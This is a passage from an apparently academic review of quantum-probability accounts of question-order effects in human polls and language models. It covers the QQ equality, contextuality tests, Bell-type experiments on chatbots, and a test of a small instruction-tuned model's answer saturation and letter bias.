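The projection model also has difficulties. Its simplest version, in which a single line represents each answer, implies a set of constraints that Boyer-Kassem and colleagues derive and call the Grand Reciprocity equations. The probability that the second answer matches the first must be the same whether the first answer is "yes" to A, "no" to A, "yes" to B or "no" to B.

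In the Clinton–Gore poll, these four probabilities were far apart:

| First answer | Share whose second answer matched |
| --- | --- |
| Clinton honest | 92% |
| Clinton not honest | 62% |
| Gore honest | 74% |
| Gore not honest | 89% |

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the equations on the same 72 data sets that Wang and colleagues used. For each data set, they compared the four probabilities in pairs, which gives six tests, and corrected for the number of tests. At least one test failed in 65 of the data sets, and the median number of failures was four. The other seven showed no significant order effect, so explaining them doesn't require a quantum model.

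Differences between respondents could be enough to make the equations fail in a poll. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that the equations hold for a whole population even if each person has different lines, but their proof gives every person's probability of matching equal weight. A poll doesn't do this, because the people who say "yes" to A may be different from those who say "no". Suppose half the population says "yes" to A with probability 0.9 and then gives a matching answer to B with probability 0.9, while the other half has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. Each person satisfies the equations, but in the pooled data, 86% of the answers match after a "yes" to A and only 54% after a "no". The failures therefore rule out the simplest version only if everyone has the same lines. The QQ equality, by contrast, still holds when averaged over people with different lines.

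The general model of Wang and Busemeyer, which uses planes and larger subspaces, does not have to satisfy the Grand Reciprocity equations. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept that such models may work, but warn that adding dimensions after a simple model fails can be ad hoc. They want researchers to say what the extra dimensions stand for. For example, if "honest" is a plane because it combines two more basic judgments, each of those judgments may correspond to a line, and a poll could test the equations on them.

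### Asking A, then B, then A again

If a pollster asks Maria about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again, she will probably repeat her first answer. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) prove in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* that the projection model cannot account for both this repetition and order effects.

If Maria is certain to repeat her answer about Clinton, answering the Gore question must leave her arrow inside the subspace for her Clinton answer. Khrennikov and colleagues show that if this holds for every combination of answers, and for slightly different starting arrows, then projecting onto the two answers gives the same result in either order. The questions are then compatible, so there are no order effects.

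Noisier kinds of quantum measurement don't solve the problem either. People would presumably give the same answer if the pollster asked a question twice in a row. Khrennikov and colleagues prove that a noisy measurement of the standard kind guarantees this only if it is an ordinary projection.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that people would repeat their first answer if asked the same question again after a different one. Khrennikov and colleagues call this almost certain, but acknowledge that they know of no systematic study. They also limit the claim to certain questions, since someone who wants a chocolate bar may change their mind after a question about losing weight. When Busemeyer and Wang repeated questions in this way, some people changed their answers and others did not. Busemeyer, writing with other colleagues, points out that this result is disputed because the instructions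 told participants to reconsider their first answer.

Repeated answers and order effects both have familiar psychological explanations. People remember what they said and don't want to contradict themselves, and the first question brings something to mind that affects the second answer. Khrennikov and colleagues anticipate that defenders of the projection model will use the first explanation. Anyone who does so has to say why ordinary psychology can't explain the order effects too, without quantum mathematics.

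### Three ways to add memory

Busemeyer and colleagues compare three models that deal with this problem. In the first, which Busemeyer had proposed earlier, the person has a belief arrow and a separate record of past answers. The first two answers come from projections, as in the original model, so the QQ equality still holds. When the pollster repeats question A, some people judge it afresh and may change their answer, while others repeat the answer they remember giving.

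The second model, which is new in their paper, applies one rule to every question. If the memory contains an answer, the person repeats it, and if not, they answer from the belief arrow. Everyone then gives the same answer to A both times. In both models, a person's remembered answer can differ from their current belief. Someone may remember calling Clinton honest but no longer feel sure of it after thinking about Gore.

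Masanao Ozawa and Andrei Khrennikov had already published a third model, in 2021, which is the most damaging to the argument that asking creates people's answers. Everyone in it starts with a definite belief about both questions, and everyone reports their current belief when asked. Answering one question can change the belief about the other, in a way that depends on the type of person:

| Type of person | Effect of answering on the other belief | The two answers |
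| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaffected | None | Match if the original beliefs match |
| Contrasting | It changes, if necessary, to disagree with the answer | Always differ |
| Assimilating | It changes, if necessary, to agree with the answer | Always match |

The mismatch probability is the share of contrasting people plus the share of unaffected people whose two beliefs differ. Neither share depends on the order of the questions, so the QQ equality always holds. Order effects still occur, because a contrasting person who believes "yes" on both questions says "yes" to whichever is asked first and "no" to the other.

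People who contrast their second answer with their first can also produce the result that was hard to explain by simple repetition. If they believe "few" on both questions about racial dislike, they answer "few" to whichever comes first and "many" to whichever comes second. Each question then gets more "many" answers when it comes second, but the two answers are equally likely to differ in either order.

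The model has 12 starting states, one for each combination of two beliefs and a type, so researchers can adjust 11 proportions to fit a poll that provides only six independent numbers. Because the model is so flexible, a good fit to one poll would be weak evidence that people come in these three types. But the equality requires no fitting, because it follows from the model whatever the proportions are.

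Busemeyer and colleagues call for more research on what people do when a pollster returns to question A. If many people change their answers without being told to reconsider, both Ozawa and Khrennikov's model and the one with a single memory rule will need changes. If everyone repeats their first answer, both models will fit, although people have definite beliefs about both questions from the start in only one of them.

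## Direct influence and contextuality

Order effects are a form of direct influence, in which the context of a question changes the probabilities of people's answers to it. Ghose (2025), in *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing*, notes that such shifts are very common in social data and do not by themselves rule out a single account that covers every context. Contextuality is a stricter notion, defined as dependence on context beyond what shifts in each question's own answer probabilities can account for. Some researchers take it as evidence that an answer did not exist before the question was asked.

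### The same question as two variables

*Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala, 2015) separates direct influence from contextuality using a theory called Contextuality-by-Default. The theory treats the answer to the zoo question as two variables, one for when the question comes first and one for when it comes second. These variables share a content (roughly, what the question asks) but have different contexts, in the terms set out in *Contextuality Analysis of the Double Slit Experiment*. Nobody observes them together, because each respondent hears the questions in only one order.

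The next step in the theory is to check whether one imaginary population could fit both halves of the poll. Each imaginary person has four answers: one to each question when A comes first, and one to each when B comes first. These answers must reproduce the poll's results in both orders, and people should change their answers between orders as rarely as possible. If 73% call zoos wrong when that question comes first and 85% do when it comes second, at least 12% of the imaginary people must answer it differently in the two orders. The poll is noncontextual if a single population can reach the minimum for both questions at once. Mathematically, that population is a joint distribution of the four answers.

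For two yes/no questions, such a population exists exactly when

|*q*| ≤ OSS.

The left side is the size of the change in the mismatch probability between the two orders. The right side, which Kang calls the order-sensitivity score, is the sum of the sizes of the two questions' order effects.

Someone who answers each question the same way in both orders has either matching answers both times or differing answers both times. The mismatch probability can therefore change only because of people who change at least one answer. When as few people as possible change their answer to each question, the share who change at least one is at most OSS, so |*q*| cannot exceed OSS. Dzhafarov and Kujala also proved the converse, that a suitable population exists whenever |*q*| is no larger than OSS. Their statistic, ΔC, equals 2(|*q*| − OSS), so a positive value indicates contextuality.

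The invented language model from earlier violates the QQ equality by eight percentage points. Its "yes" rates rise by 12 points for the zoo question and 7 points for the question about living free when each comes second, so OSS is 19 points. Because OSS is larger than the violation, the model's answers are noncontextual.

As an example of contextuality, suppose half of respondents say "yes" to each question in either order. When A comes first, everyone gives the same answer to both questions, and when B comes first, everyone gives opposite answers. Neither "yes" rate changes, so OSS is zero and a pollster who looked at each question separately would see no order effect, but |*q*| is 1.

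### Contextuality in human answers

In the Clinton–Gore poll, |*q*| is .003 and OSS is .148, far more than the condition requires. In the Rose–Jackson poll, |*q*| is .151 and OSS is .250, so it is also noncontextual, even though it clearly breaks the QQ equality. (Dzhafarov and colleagues print a ΔC of −0.422 for this poll, whereas these figures give −0.198. Both values make it noncontextual.) Kang adds that passing the test shows only that direct influence is large enough to allow for the violation, not that it caused it.

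Answers that satisfy the QQ equality are always noncontextual, because *q* is then zero. The projection model, in which asking a question creates the answer, satisfies the equality and therefore predicts that poll results will be noncontextual. A noncontextual result is therefore not evidence that people had their answers beforehand.

Dzhafarov and colleagues applied the condition to 73 pairs of questions, mostly from the polls in which Wang and colleagues had tested the QQ equality. ΔC was negative for all but six pairs. For five of the six, the data were consistent with the QQ equality (*p* between .06 and .47), and so with no contextuality. For the sixth, |*q*| exceeded OSS by about three percentage points, and the test of the equality gave *p* = .008. But if the equality always holds, the chance that at least one of 73 tests gives a *p* below .01 is 52%.

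Other kinds of experiment gave the same result. In one, about 150 people judged which side of an ambiguous drawing of a staircase was in front when it was tilted at different angles. In another, people explained 23 ambiguous phrases, such as "apple chip", after reading words that hinted at one meaning or another. ΔC was negative for the staircase and for every phrase. Dzhafarov and colleagues also asked a few participants to match dots, circles and shapes on a screen, with 1,000 to 2,000 trials per person in each experiment. The researchers had to turn these measurements into yes/no variables by choosing cut-off points, and no choice gave a positive ΔC. They proposed, as a working hypothesis, that human behaviour is generally noncontextual.

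Counterexamples to that hypothesis have since appeared. *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (2017) reports experimental evidence of contextuality in human choices, and *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* (Sulis and Khan, 2023) describes such evidence as slowly emerging in psychology. Sulis and Khan's simulation of ant colonies choosing a nest came close to contextuality but did not reach it.

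Whether data count as contextual also depends on which variables researchers use to describe them. Dzhafarov and Kujala (2022) show in *Contextuality and Informational Redundancy* that a noncontextual set of variables can become contextual when researchers add new variables calculated entirely from the old ones. This makes contextuality harder to treat as a direct sign of how a person or a model arrives at an answer.

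### Bell-type tests on language models

Several claims of contextuality in language models rely on a test borrowed from physics. In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini for a good example of the phrase "The Animal Acts". The options came from two pairs of animals (horse or bear, tiger or cat) and two pairs of sounds (growling or whinnying, snorting or meowing). Combining each animal pair with each sound pair gives four conditions.

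Score horse, tiger, growls and snorts as +1 and the alternatives as −1. The correlation in each condition is the average product of the two scores. Aerts and colleagues added three of the correlations and subtracted the one for horse or bear with growls or whinnies. If *a* and *a′* are fixed answers to the two animal choices, and *b* and *b′* to the two sound choices, the total is

*a′*(*b′* + *b*) + *a*(*b′* − *b*).

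One bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. An average over many people with fixed answers must therefore lie between −2 and 2. This is the CHSH inequality, a version of the one John Bell derived in 1964. Measurements on entangled particles can reach about 2.83, and the largest total arithmetic allows is 4.

In an earlier experiment, the answers of 81 people gave a value of 2.42. Aerts and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini each do the task 81 times. With a prompt that encouraged imagination, ChatGPT's answers gave 2.25 and Gemini's gave 2.12. With a neutral prompt, the values were 3.09 and 4. They conclude that ordinary probability theory cannot describe the answers, and that words combine in people and models much as entangled particles do.

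However, the limit of 2 applies only if the answer probabilities for each choice stay the same whatever it is paired with. With the neutral prompt, ChatGPT chose "snorts" over "meows" every time when the animals were a horse and a bear but, unsurprisingly since cats meow, only 3.7% of the time when they were a tiger and a cat. Contextuality-by-Default raises the limit to allow for such shifts, and this shift alone raises it from 2 to 3.93, well above 3.09. Dzhafarov and colleagues had already made the same correction to the human data and found no contextuality.

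Aerts and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by distinguishing physical distance from meaning. Physicists need to exclude direct influence to show that distant particles are connected, whereas Aerts and colleagues claim only that words behave differently in combination, which direct influence already explains. Sienicki (2026), commenting on an earlier version of their paper, argues that the calculation is not a Bell test because each prompt contains the condition and can change the model's internal state. Sienicki also notes that a total of 4 exceeds the quantum limit, so it cannot indicate stronger quantum entanglement.

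*The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on 32 models. Separate copies of a model, each with a persona such as a bus driver or a foreign surgeon, interpreted sentences containing two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat". Of 1,621 combinations of model, words and settings, 577 gave a total above 2. Agostino and colleagues infer that context helps to create meaning instead of acting on an existing one. But a persona can directly influence how a model reads either word, and *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025), which introduced the method, acknowledges that such shifts complicate the interpretation. The totals also clustered near 2, and each came from only ten trials. A correlation of 0.5 estimated from ten trials is typically off by 0.27, and each total combines four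 correlations, so many could exceed 2 by chance.

### Pronouns after a sentence about someone else

Tests that allow for direct influence are more informative, and their results for language models are mixed. *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2024) reports contextuality on a large scale, using two methods that allow for direct influence. Kang describes two later studies. Tuan found direct influence but no contextuality in a pilot test of AI agents for businesses, while Kumar and colleagues (2026) found contextuality when models chose pronouns.

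Kumar and colleagues gave models sentences such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash" and asked them to fill the blank with "she" or "he". The blank refers to the customer, whose gender is unstated. Some prompts began with another sentence, "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair." This "she" refers to the technician, so it gives no evidence of the customer's gender.

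Without the extra sentence, the choices of four of the five models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. With it, the correlation weakened and in most cases disappeared. In most models, the technician's pronoun then predicted the choice better than the stereotype or any other feature the researchers examined. Unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" generally had smaller effects. This is good evidence of direct influence, and by the criterion of invariance it counts against a stable gender stereotype in these models.

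Kumar and colleagues then looked for contextuality in 180 pairs of sentences. Each pair had one sentence about each person. They also tested whether the models could identify who the blank referred to.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Contextual pairs | Correct person identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 | 27% | 62% |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 52% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 39% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 22% | 58% |
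| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 | 19% | 45% |

The results depended heavily on the order of the options. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs were contextual when the prompt listed the masculine pronoun first, compared with 3% when it listed the feminine pronoun first. Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern. For most models, there was also little overlap between the pairs that were contextual under one order and those that were contextual under the other.

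The last column suggests that some of the influence may simply come from models misreading whom the sentence describes. With only two people to choose from, guessing would be right half the time, and none of the models did much better than 74%. A model that takes the blank to mean the technician should repeat the technician's pronoun, so its choice is little evidence of how it views customers.

According to the paper's appendix, the two contexts in the contextuality test are the two sentence orders, with either the technician's or the customer's sentence first. In each order, the researchers fixed the pronoun in the first sentence, and the model chose only the one in the second. Contextuality-by-Default compares a respondent's answer to a question asked first with their answer to the same question asked second, but here the researchers supplied the first answer themselves.

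The appendix also gives a formula that cannot produce the reported results. It calculates the correlation between the two pronouns by multiplying their separate probabilities, as if the choices were independent, where Dzhafarov and colleagues use the probability that both occur together. Code the pronouns as +1 and −1, and let their averages be *x*₁ and *x*₂ in one order and *y*₁ and *y*₂ in the other. If the choices are independent, the difference between the two correlations is

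*x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂ = *x*₂(*x*₁ − *y*₁) + *y*₁(*x*₂ − *y*₂).

None of the averages can exceed 1 in absolute value, so this difference can never exceed the sum of the two shifts, and ΔC can never be positive. The figures of 19% to 52% must therefore come from a different calculation from the printed one. Perhaps the second probability in the product was conditional on the first pronoun, which would make the formula correct, but the percentages are hard to rely on without knowing whether it was.

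Sampling error is a further concern because Kumar and colleagues count a pair as contextual whenever the estimated ΔC is above zero, however slightly. By that rule, six of the 73 human question pairs would also be contextual. The problem is worst when a model almost always chooses the same pronoun, because |*q*| and OSS may then both be tiny. With 200 answers, roughly the minimum in this experiment, a share of 2% has a typical random error of one percentage point, which can easily change whether |*q*| or OSS is larger.

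Even a correct and precise finding of contextuality would not identify the mechanism behind it. The finding would rule out repetition of the earlier pronoun only at a uniform rate, although Kumar and colleagues argue that it rules out simple repetition. Suppose the first pronoun is feminine half the time, and a model repeats it 90% of the time when the technician's sentence comes first and 60% of the time when the customer's does. The mismatch probabilities are 0.10 and 0.40, so |*q*| is 0.30. Each person still gets a feminine pronoun half the time in either position, so OSS is zero. The result is contextual even though the model is only repeating the earlier pronoun, at a rate that depends on which sentence comes first.

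Kumar and colleagues suggest that models may actively construct their inferences from the other person's pronoun, which would mean that they construct a gender bias anew in each setting. The large shifts in pronoun choice give this some support, because they show that a bias measured with single sentences didn't carry over to longer texts. The contextuality results add little support, because a fixed habit of repeating pronouns at different rates could also produce them.

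Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had no human comparison, so it is also unclear whether people would do better. *Robust Pronoun Use Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) found that adding one sentence about another person sharply reduced models' accuracy on a related pronoun task, which the paper describes as simple for humans. In that task, however, the text had already established the correct pronoun. Kumar and colleagues' experiment left the customer's pronoun open, and people who have to guess may also follow an irrelevant hint.

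Choosing a pronoun for an unknown customer is not a value judgment either. The model has no evidence about the customer's gender but must pick "she" or "he", so even a weak cue can decide the answer. A model asked about zoos may have learned many considerations on both sides, and its answer could be just as easy to shift or much harder.

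## The QQ equality tested on a language model

A single language model can answer both question orders in a QQ equality test, because each order can have its own conversation. In July 2026, Kang ran this test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. The model answered without writing out any reasoning first.

### From single tokens to pairs of answers

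The equality concerns pairs of answers, so Kang needed the probability of every combination of answers in each order. For two questions, A and B, the procedure is as follows:

1. Ask question A and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.
2. Write "yes" into the conversation as the model's own answer, ask question B and read the probabilities again. In a separate copy of the conversation, do the same with "no" written in.
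3. Multiply the probability of each first answer by the probabilities that follow it, which gives the probability of each pair of answers.
4. Start again with question B first.
5. If the options have letters, repeat everything with the letters swapped.

Committing each answer in turn shows what the model does after an answer it would almost never give. If "no" has probability 0.001, random sampling would produce it about once in a thousand conversations. Kang instead commits "no" directly and gives the result a weight of 0.001.

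Testing the equality requires asking both questions in the same conversation. Asking them separately and multiplying the probabilities would be quicker, but it treats the two answers as independent, so it would give no order effects and a *q* of zero for any model, even one that always copied its first answer. For the invented model from earlier, the probability of a yes when each question comes first is 0.80 for animals having a right to live free and 0.73 for zoos being wrong. Multiplying gives a mismatch probability of 0.80 × 0.27 + 0.20 × 0.73 = 0.36 in both orders, whereas the true figures are 0.13 and 0.21.

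### Questions and instructions

Ten of Kang's 18 question pairs, including the Clinton–Gore pair and the questions about racial dislike, came word for word from earlier opinion surveys. For three more, Kang changed the names in survey questions, for example from Clinton and Gore to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorised published results. Kang wrote the other five. One of these describes two applicants for a software job and asks whether each should get an interview. One applicant has a two-year gap in employment, and the other has changed jobs five times in six years.

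For the 13 survey and name-changed pairs, the model had to answer with the letter A or B. A key above each question showed which answer each letter stood for, such as A for "A few" and B for "Many". Kang tested both ways of assigning the letters and averaged the results. For the five new pairs, the model answered with the words "Yes" and "No".

In the basic prompt, Kang instructed the model to answer a series of judgment questions without explaining. For eight pairs with a known survey year, Kang also used a persona prompt, which asked for the answer an average adult American survey respondent would have given that year.

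Kang set the criteria in advance. A pair satisfied the equality if *q* was within 0.02 of zero. It counted as saturated if one answer had a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the readings. There were two orders and two mappings, and each combination had one reading for the first question and two for the second, so each lettered pair had 12 readings.

| Result | Basic instruction | Survey-respondent persona |
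| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs tested | 18 | 8 |
| Equality satisfied | 5 | 2 |
| Equality violated | 13 | 6 |
| Saturated | 17 | 7 |
| Certified contextual | 0 | 0 |
| Contextuality unresolved | 2 | 3 |

People's answers satisfied the equality in nearly all of the polls that Wang and colleagues analysed, while this model's answers usually violated it. Two of the 13 violations are small, with *q* at −0.023 and −0.049, and a poll the size of the Clinton–Gore one would probably have been too small to detect them. In the other 11, the absolute value of *q* is between 0.18 and 0.98.

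The order effects were also much larger than in a typical poll. The order-sensitivity score (OSS) was at least 0.50 for 12 of the 18 pairs. For Clinton and Gore it was 0.74, compared with 0.15 among the people Gallup interviewed.

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the results. Kang had planned to suspect it if changing the names altered OSS by more than 0.3 in at least two of the three matched pairs, but this happened in only one. But three pairs are too few to rule out memorisation.

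### The equality when every answer is certain

Saturation changes what the equality measures. Suppose a model is completely certain of every answer. Changing the question order can then only leave an answer as it was or reverse it completely, which allows three outcomes:

| Answers that reverse with the order | *q* | OSS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 or −1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 |

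If changing the question order reverses one answer, the two answers match in one order and differ in the other. If it reverses both, they either match in both orders or differ in both. A saturated model therefore satisfies the equality whenever the order reverses both answers or neither, whereas the shifts in the Clinton–Gore poll were small and balanced. In three of the five pairs that satisfied the equality, OSS was below 0.01, so it held only because the order made almost no difference.

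Even those three pairs are not good evidence of stable attitudes, because a model that always picked the letter A would also get zero for both *q* and OSS.

The table also shows why Kang found no certified contextuality. When every answer is certain, *q* cannot exceed OSS, so the answers cannot count as contextual, however the model produces them. In one unresolved pair, *q* and OSS were both 0.981, close to the values for a single reversed answer. An average over the two label mappings can look contextual even when neither mapping does, because opposite order effects can cancel out while *q* does not.

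### A pair with large order effects and a *q* of zero

One survey pair, which Kang labels s1-07, satisfied the equality despite large order effects. Averaged over the two label mappings, the probabilities were:

| Answers | Question A first | Question B first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | .387 | .000 |
| Yes to one, no to the other | .000 | .000 |
| No to both | .613 | 1.000 |

The probability of "yes" is 0.387 for both questions when A comes first and zero for both when B comes first. OSS is therefore 0.774. But the two answers always match, so the mismatch probability is zero in both orders, which makes *q* zero.

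A model that copied its first answer would produce this table, and so would a model that applied a norm of treating both sides alike. The second explanation is possible here because Kang classes the question pair as one about reciprocity.

The 0.387 is misleading because it averages two very different probabilities. Since the answers always match and "yes" never occurs when question B comes first, OSS under each mapping must be twice the probability of "yes" to question A in first position. Kang reports an OSS of 1.358 when the letter A stood for "yes" and 0.189 when the letter B did, so the model said "yes" to question A with probability 0.68 under one mapping and 0.09 under the other. In log-odds, the model leaned 0.76 towards "no" and 1.50 towards the letter A, so on this question its preference for a letter was about twice as strong as its preference for an answer.

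### The Clinton–Gore pair under two label mappings

For the Clinton–Gore pair (s1-01 in Kang's tables), *q* was +0.92 when the letter B stood for "yes" and −0.56 when A did. A *q* of +0.92 means that the model gave different answers about the two men at least 92% of the time in one question order and at most 8% of the time in the other. The direction reversed when A stood for "yes", and the order that had produced different answers at most 8% of the time produced them at least 56% of the time.

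The two values average +0.18. On its own, this average would suggest a moderate violation in one direction, but neither mapping produced one.

Swapping the letters made four of the 13 lettered pairs satisfy the equality after they had violated it. That count understates the effect of the swap because it leaves out the Clinton–Gore pair, which violates the equality under both mappings but in opposite directions. For eight of the 13 pairs, the swap changed *q* or OSS by more than 0.3.

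Letters don't explain every order effect, however. With the survey-respondent persona, *q* for the Blair–Brown pair was −1.00. The average can only be −1 if both mappings give −1, so the model's answers matched in one order and differed in the other whichever letter stood for "yes".

The persona changed many of the answers without making them less certain. In one pair from 1979, *q* went from −0.01 to −1.00. Across the eight pairs that Kang tested with and without the persona, one answer had a probability above 0.99 in 78% of the readings without it and 79% with it.

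### Where near-certain answers come from

When asked whether Clinton is honest, a model may give "yes" a probability of 0.999 because it has a firm view of Clinton, because its training rewarded committing to one answer, or because it favors the letter that happens to stand for "yes". Kang lists all three as possible causes of saturation, and *q* alone cannot distinguish them.

There is good evidence that instruction tuning can make a model nearly certain to choose one answer even when it holds no view that favors that answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose one option with probability 70% and another with probability 30%. It chose the first option in all 200 attempts, although it described the 70/30 split correctly when asked. OLMo-2's developers released versions from each stage of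 training, and the model's choices moved further from the requested percentages at every stage after the base model.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found a similar effect when models chose a number from a set of 30. In all 15 comparisons, the instruction-tuned model spread its choices less evenly than its base model did. One tuned model gave a single number a probability of 0.9996. That doesn't show that the model holds a firm opinion about the number, so a probability of 0.999 for "Clinton is honest" is weak evidence of a firm opinion about Clinton.

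Saturation is also common outside Kang's test. Armstrong's study of earlier answers included Kang's model among its 22. When asked single questions such as whether chess is a sport, that model gave one answer a probability of at least 0.99 in 88% of the cases Armstrong examined. The share was 67% across 19 instruction-tuned models, though the two smallest models never reached that probability. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), whose models included GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82.7% of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 attempts. Swapping the letters had no effect in that study, so newer models may remain saturated without sharing the strong letter preferences that Kang found.

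The order effects and the letter swaps count against firm views on many of these questions, although *q* cannot identify the cause of a near-certain answer. If the model had a firm view of both Blair and Brown, asking about one of them first would not reverse its answer about either. By the criterion of invariance, the model lacks a stable attitude to at least one of the two men when it answers as a survey respondent. The reversal may just reflect a habit about what to say after a "yes" or a "no", so it doesn't show that the model constructs an evaluation from considerations about the two men.

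### One small model

This evidence about the equality comes from one small model, 18 English question pairs and two sets of instructions. No later test of the equality on a language model seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Armstrong's November study cites Kang but measures how much a committed answer shifts the next one, not whether the mismatch probability stays the same. When Armstrong told Kang's model to answer as an adult taking an opinion survey, an earlier "Yes" made "Yes" more likely on the next question in 12% of the question pairs, compared with 81% when the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant. A result for the QQ equality under one of these prompts may therefore not hold under the other.

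*Emergent Non-Classical Probabilistic Structure in Large Language Models Under Contextual Modulations* reports order effects in several models and violations of the law of total probability. According to this law, the probability of "yes" to a question should equal the average probability of "yes" after each possible answer to an earlier question, weighted by how likely those answers are. Any order effect on the second question violates the law, whatever its cause, so this test is much less specific than the QQ equality.

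### Designs that could make the test informative

Raising the temperature would spread out a saturated model's answers by pushing them all towards 50/50, but it wouldn't show whether a view, a habit or an option's letter had produced them. It may also be impractical. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o would have needed a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70/30 split, and the highest setting available was 2.

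A base model has not had the training that seems to concentrate answers, so its probabilities are probably more spread out. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. The models answered in their own words as interview participants, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options. The base models' answers were closer to the real distribution in every comparison. For Qwen3-14B, the average error was 0.26 for the base model and 0.46 for the tuned one, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

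This kind of spread reflects the range of people who might have written the text, not one respondent's indecision. A "yes" about Clinton makes it more likely that the speaker is a Democrat, and so makes a "yes" about Gore more likely. If a base model perfectly imitated a population with fixed opinions, its answers would be correlated but would show no order effects, and *q* would be zero. If a base model did show order effects that satisfied the equality, it might have learned them from text by people who show such effects. That would be evidence about how well it imitates people, and only indirectly about any attitude of its own.

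**Mixtures of personas.** A researcher could give a model hundreds of personas, ask each one the questions in both orders and average the results. The spread would then come from disagreement between the personas, as it does between people in a poll. But each persona may still be saturated. Jang and colleagues tested 100 combinations of question and persona on GPT-4o, 50 times each, and in 57 of them the answer never changed.

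Opposite violations can then cancel out, as they can between groups in a poll. If 20 of 100 personas had a *q* of 1, another 20 had a *q* of −1 and the rest had a *q* of zero, the mixture would satisfy the equality. The differences between personas may also be the wrong size. In the tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues, tuned models about doubled the real differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while base models reduced them to about 70%. A mixture that satisfied the equality would resemble a human population in that respect, but it would not show what the model answers without a persona.

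**Graded answers.** A rating from 0 to 100 can change by a few points where a yes/no answer would stay the same. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used ratings to find out whether a steady yes/no answer was really robust or merely saturated. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families rated the two possible actions in each of 20 moral dilemmas, on several scales and in several wordings. The difference between the two ratings gave a stance, θ, from −1 to 1. Huang then modelled the probability of choosing one of the actions in a yes/no question as

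1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*)),

where *m* is how far a change in the form of the question moves the model, and *s* is small if the model becomes certain as soon as it leans slightly to one side.

Suppose *m* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.05. When θ is 0.4, changing the form of the question only moves the probability from 0.9975 to 0.99995. When θ is zero, the same change moves it from 0.12 to 0.88. The model is equally easy to influence in both cases, but saturation hides this when the model is far from undecided.

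Huang's results showed the same distinction. GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning switched off, was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet changing whether "yes" or "no" meant approval barely affected its answers, so it was robust. Gemini 3 Flash also seemed unaffected on average, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted model indicated two large biases that worked in opposite directions.

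Researchers could use the same method for order effects by treating an earlier question as the change in form. A rating in the middle of the scale would mean a mild or mixed evaluation, and a shift in the rating would measure the earlier question's effect. Log-odds can also reveal changes that saturation hides. A move from 0.999 to 0.9999 looks negligible as a probability but is a shift of 2.3 in log-odds, the unit Armstrong used. Neither measure tests the QQ equality, because the equality is about the probabilities of yes/no answers. Converting ratings to "yes" and "no" would require a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off could affect the result.

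Busemeyer and Wang asked people question A, then question B, then A again, but people may remember their first answer. With a model, the researcher can keep the first answer in the transcript or leave it out. Comparing the model's answer to A after A and B with its answer after B alone shows how much the first answer matters. Kang's procedure already provides the answer to A after B alone.

The researcher could also put an answer to A that the model would almost never give into the transcript as the model's own. If the model repeats that answer when asked A again after B, its consistency comes from the transcript. If it returns to its usual answer, the cause is probably something that existed before the conversation, such as a learned evaluation or a letter preference, and swapping the letters would help to distinguish the two. If the answer to A changes only after a particular answer to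 B, the answer to B has influenced it. The test compares two answers to the same question in a single conversation, so even a saturated model could give an informative result by reversing its answer.

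## Do survey answers survive changes that should not matter?

Kang's model reversed some of its answers when the letters A and B changed places. Each conversation in that test contained two questions, but researchers usually ask a model survey questions one at a time, each in a new conversation, so an earlier question cannot affect the answer. The wording, the order of the options and the permitted form of reply still can, so researchers can also use single questions to test whether answers stay the same when these features change.

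### Simulating people and questioning the model

Some researchers give surveys to models to simulate a human population. They describe respondents to the model and check whether its answers match those of real people. Others want to find out what the model itself favours. Both groups use the same questionnaires, but a result that is good for one aim can be bad for the other.

If 60% of a country opposes zoos, a good simulation of that country opposes them in 60% of its answers. A model that firmly opposes zoos will give that answer nearly every time, so without further instructions it simulates the country poorly. A good simulation should also respond to wording as people do. Americans are much more willing to spend on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare", so a simulation of Americans should be too. But if a model's own answer changed that much between two phrases for the same programmes,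 that would be evidence against a stable attitude.

Language models often simulate people poorly. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared simulated choices with 3,982 real decisions about policy proposals in Chile. The simulated choices matched the real ones 51% to 61% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt, while guessing would match 50%. A simple predictor based on each proposal's popularity did better. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models that represented different countries gave very similar answers for all of them, close to the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension.

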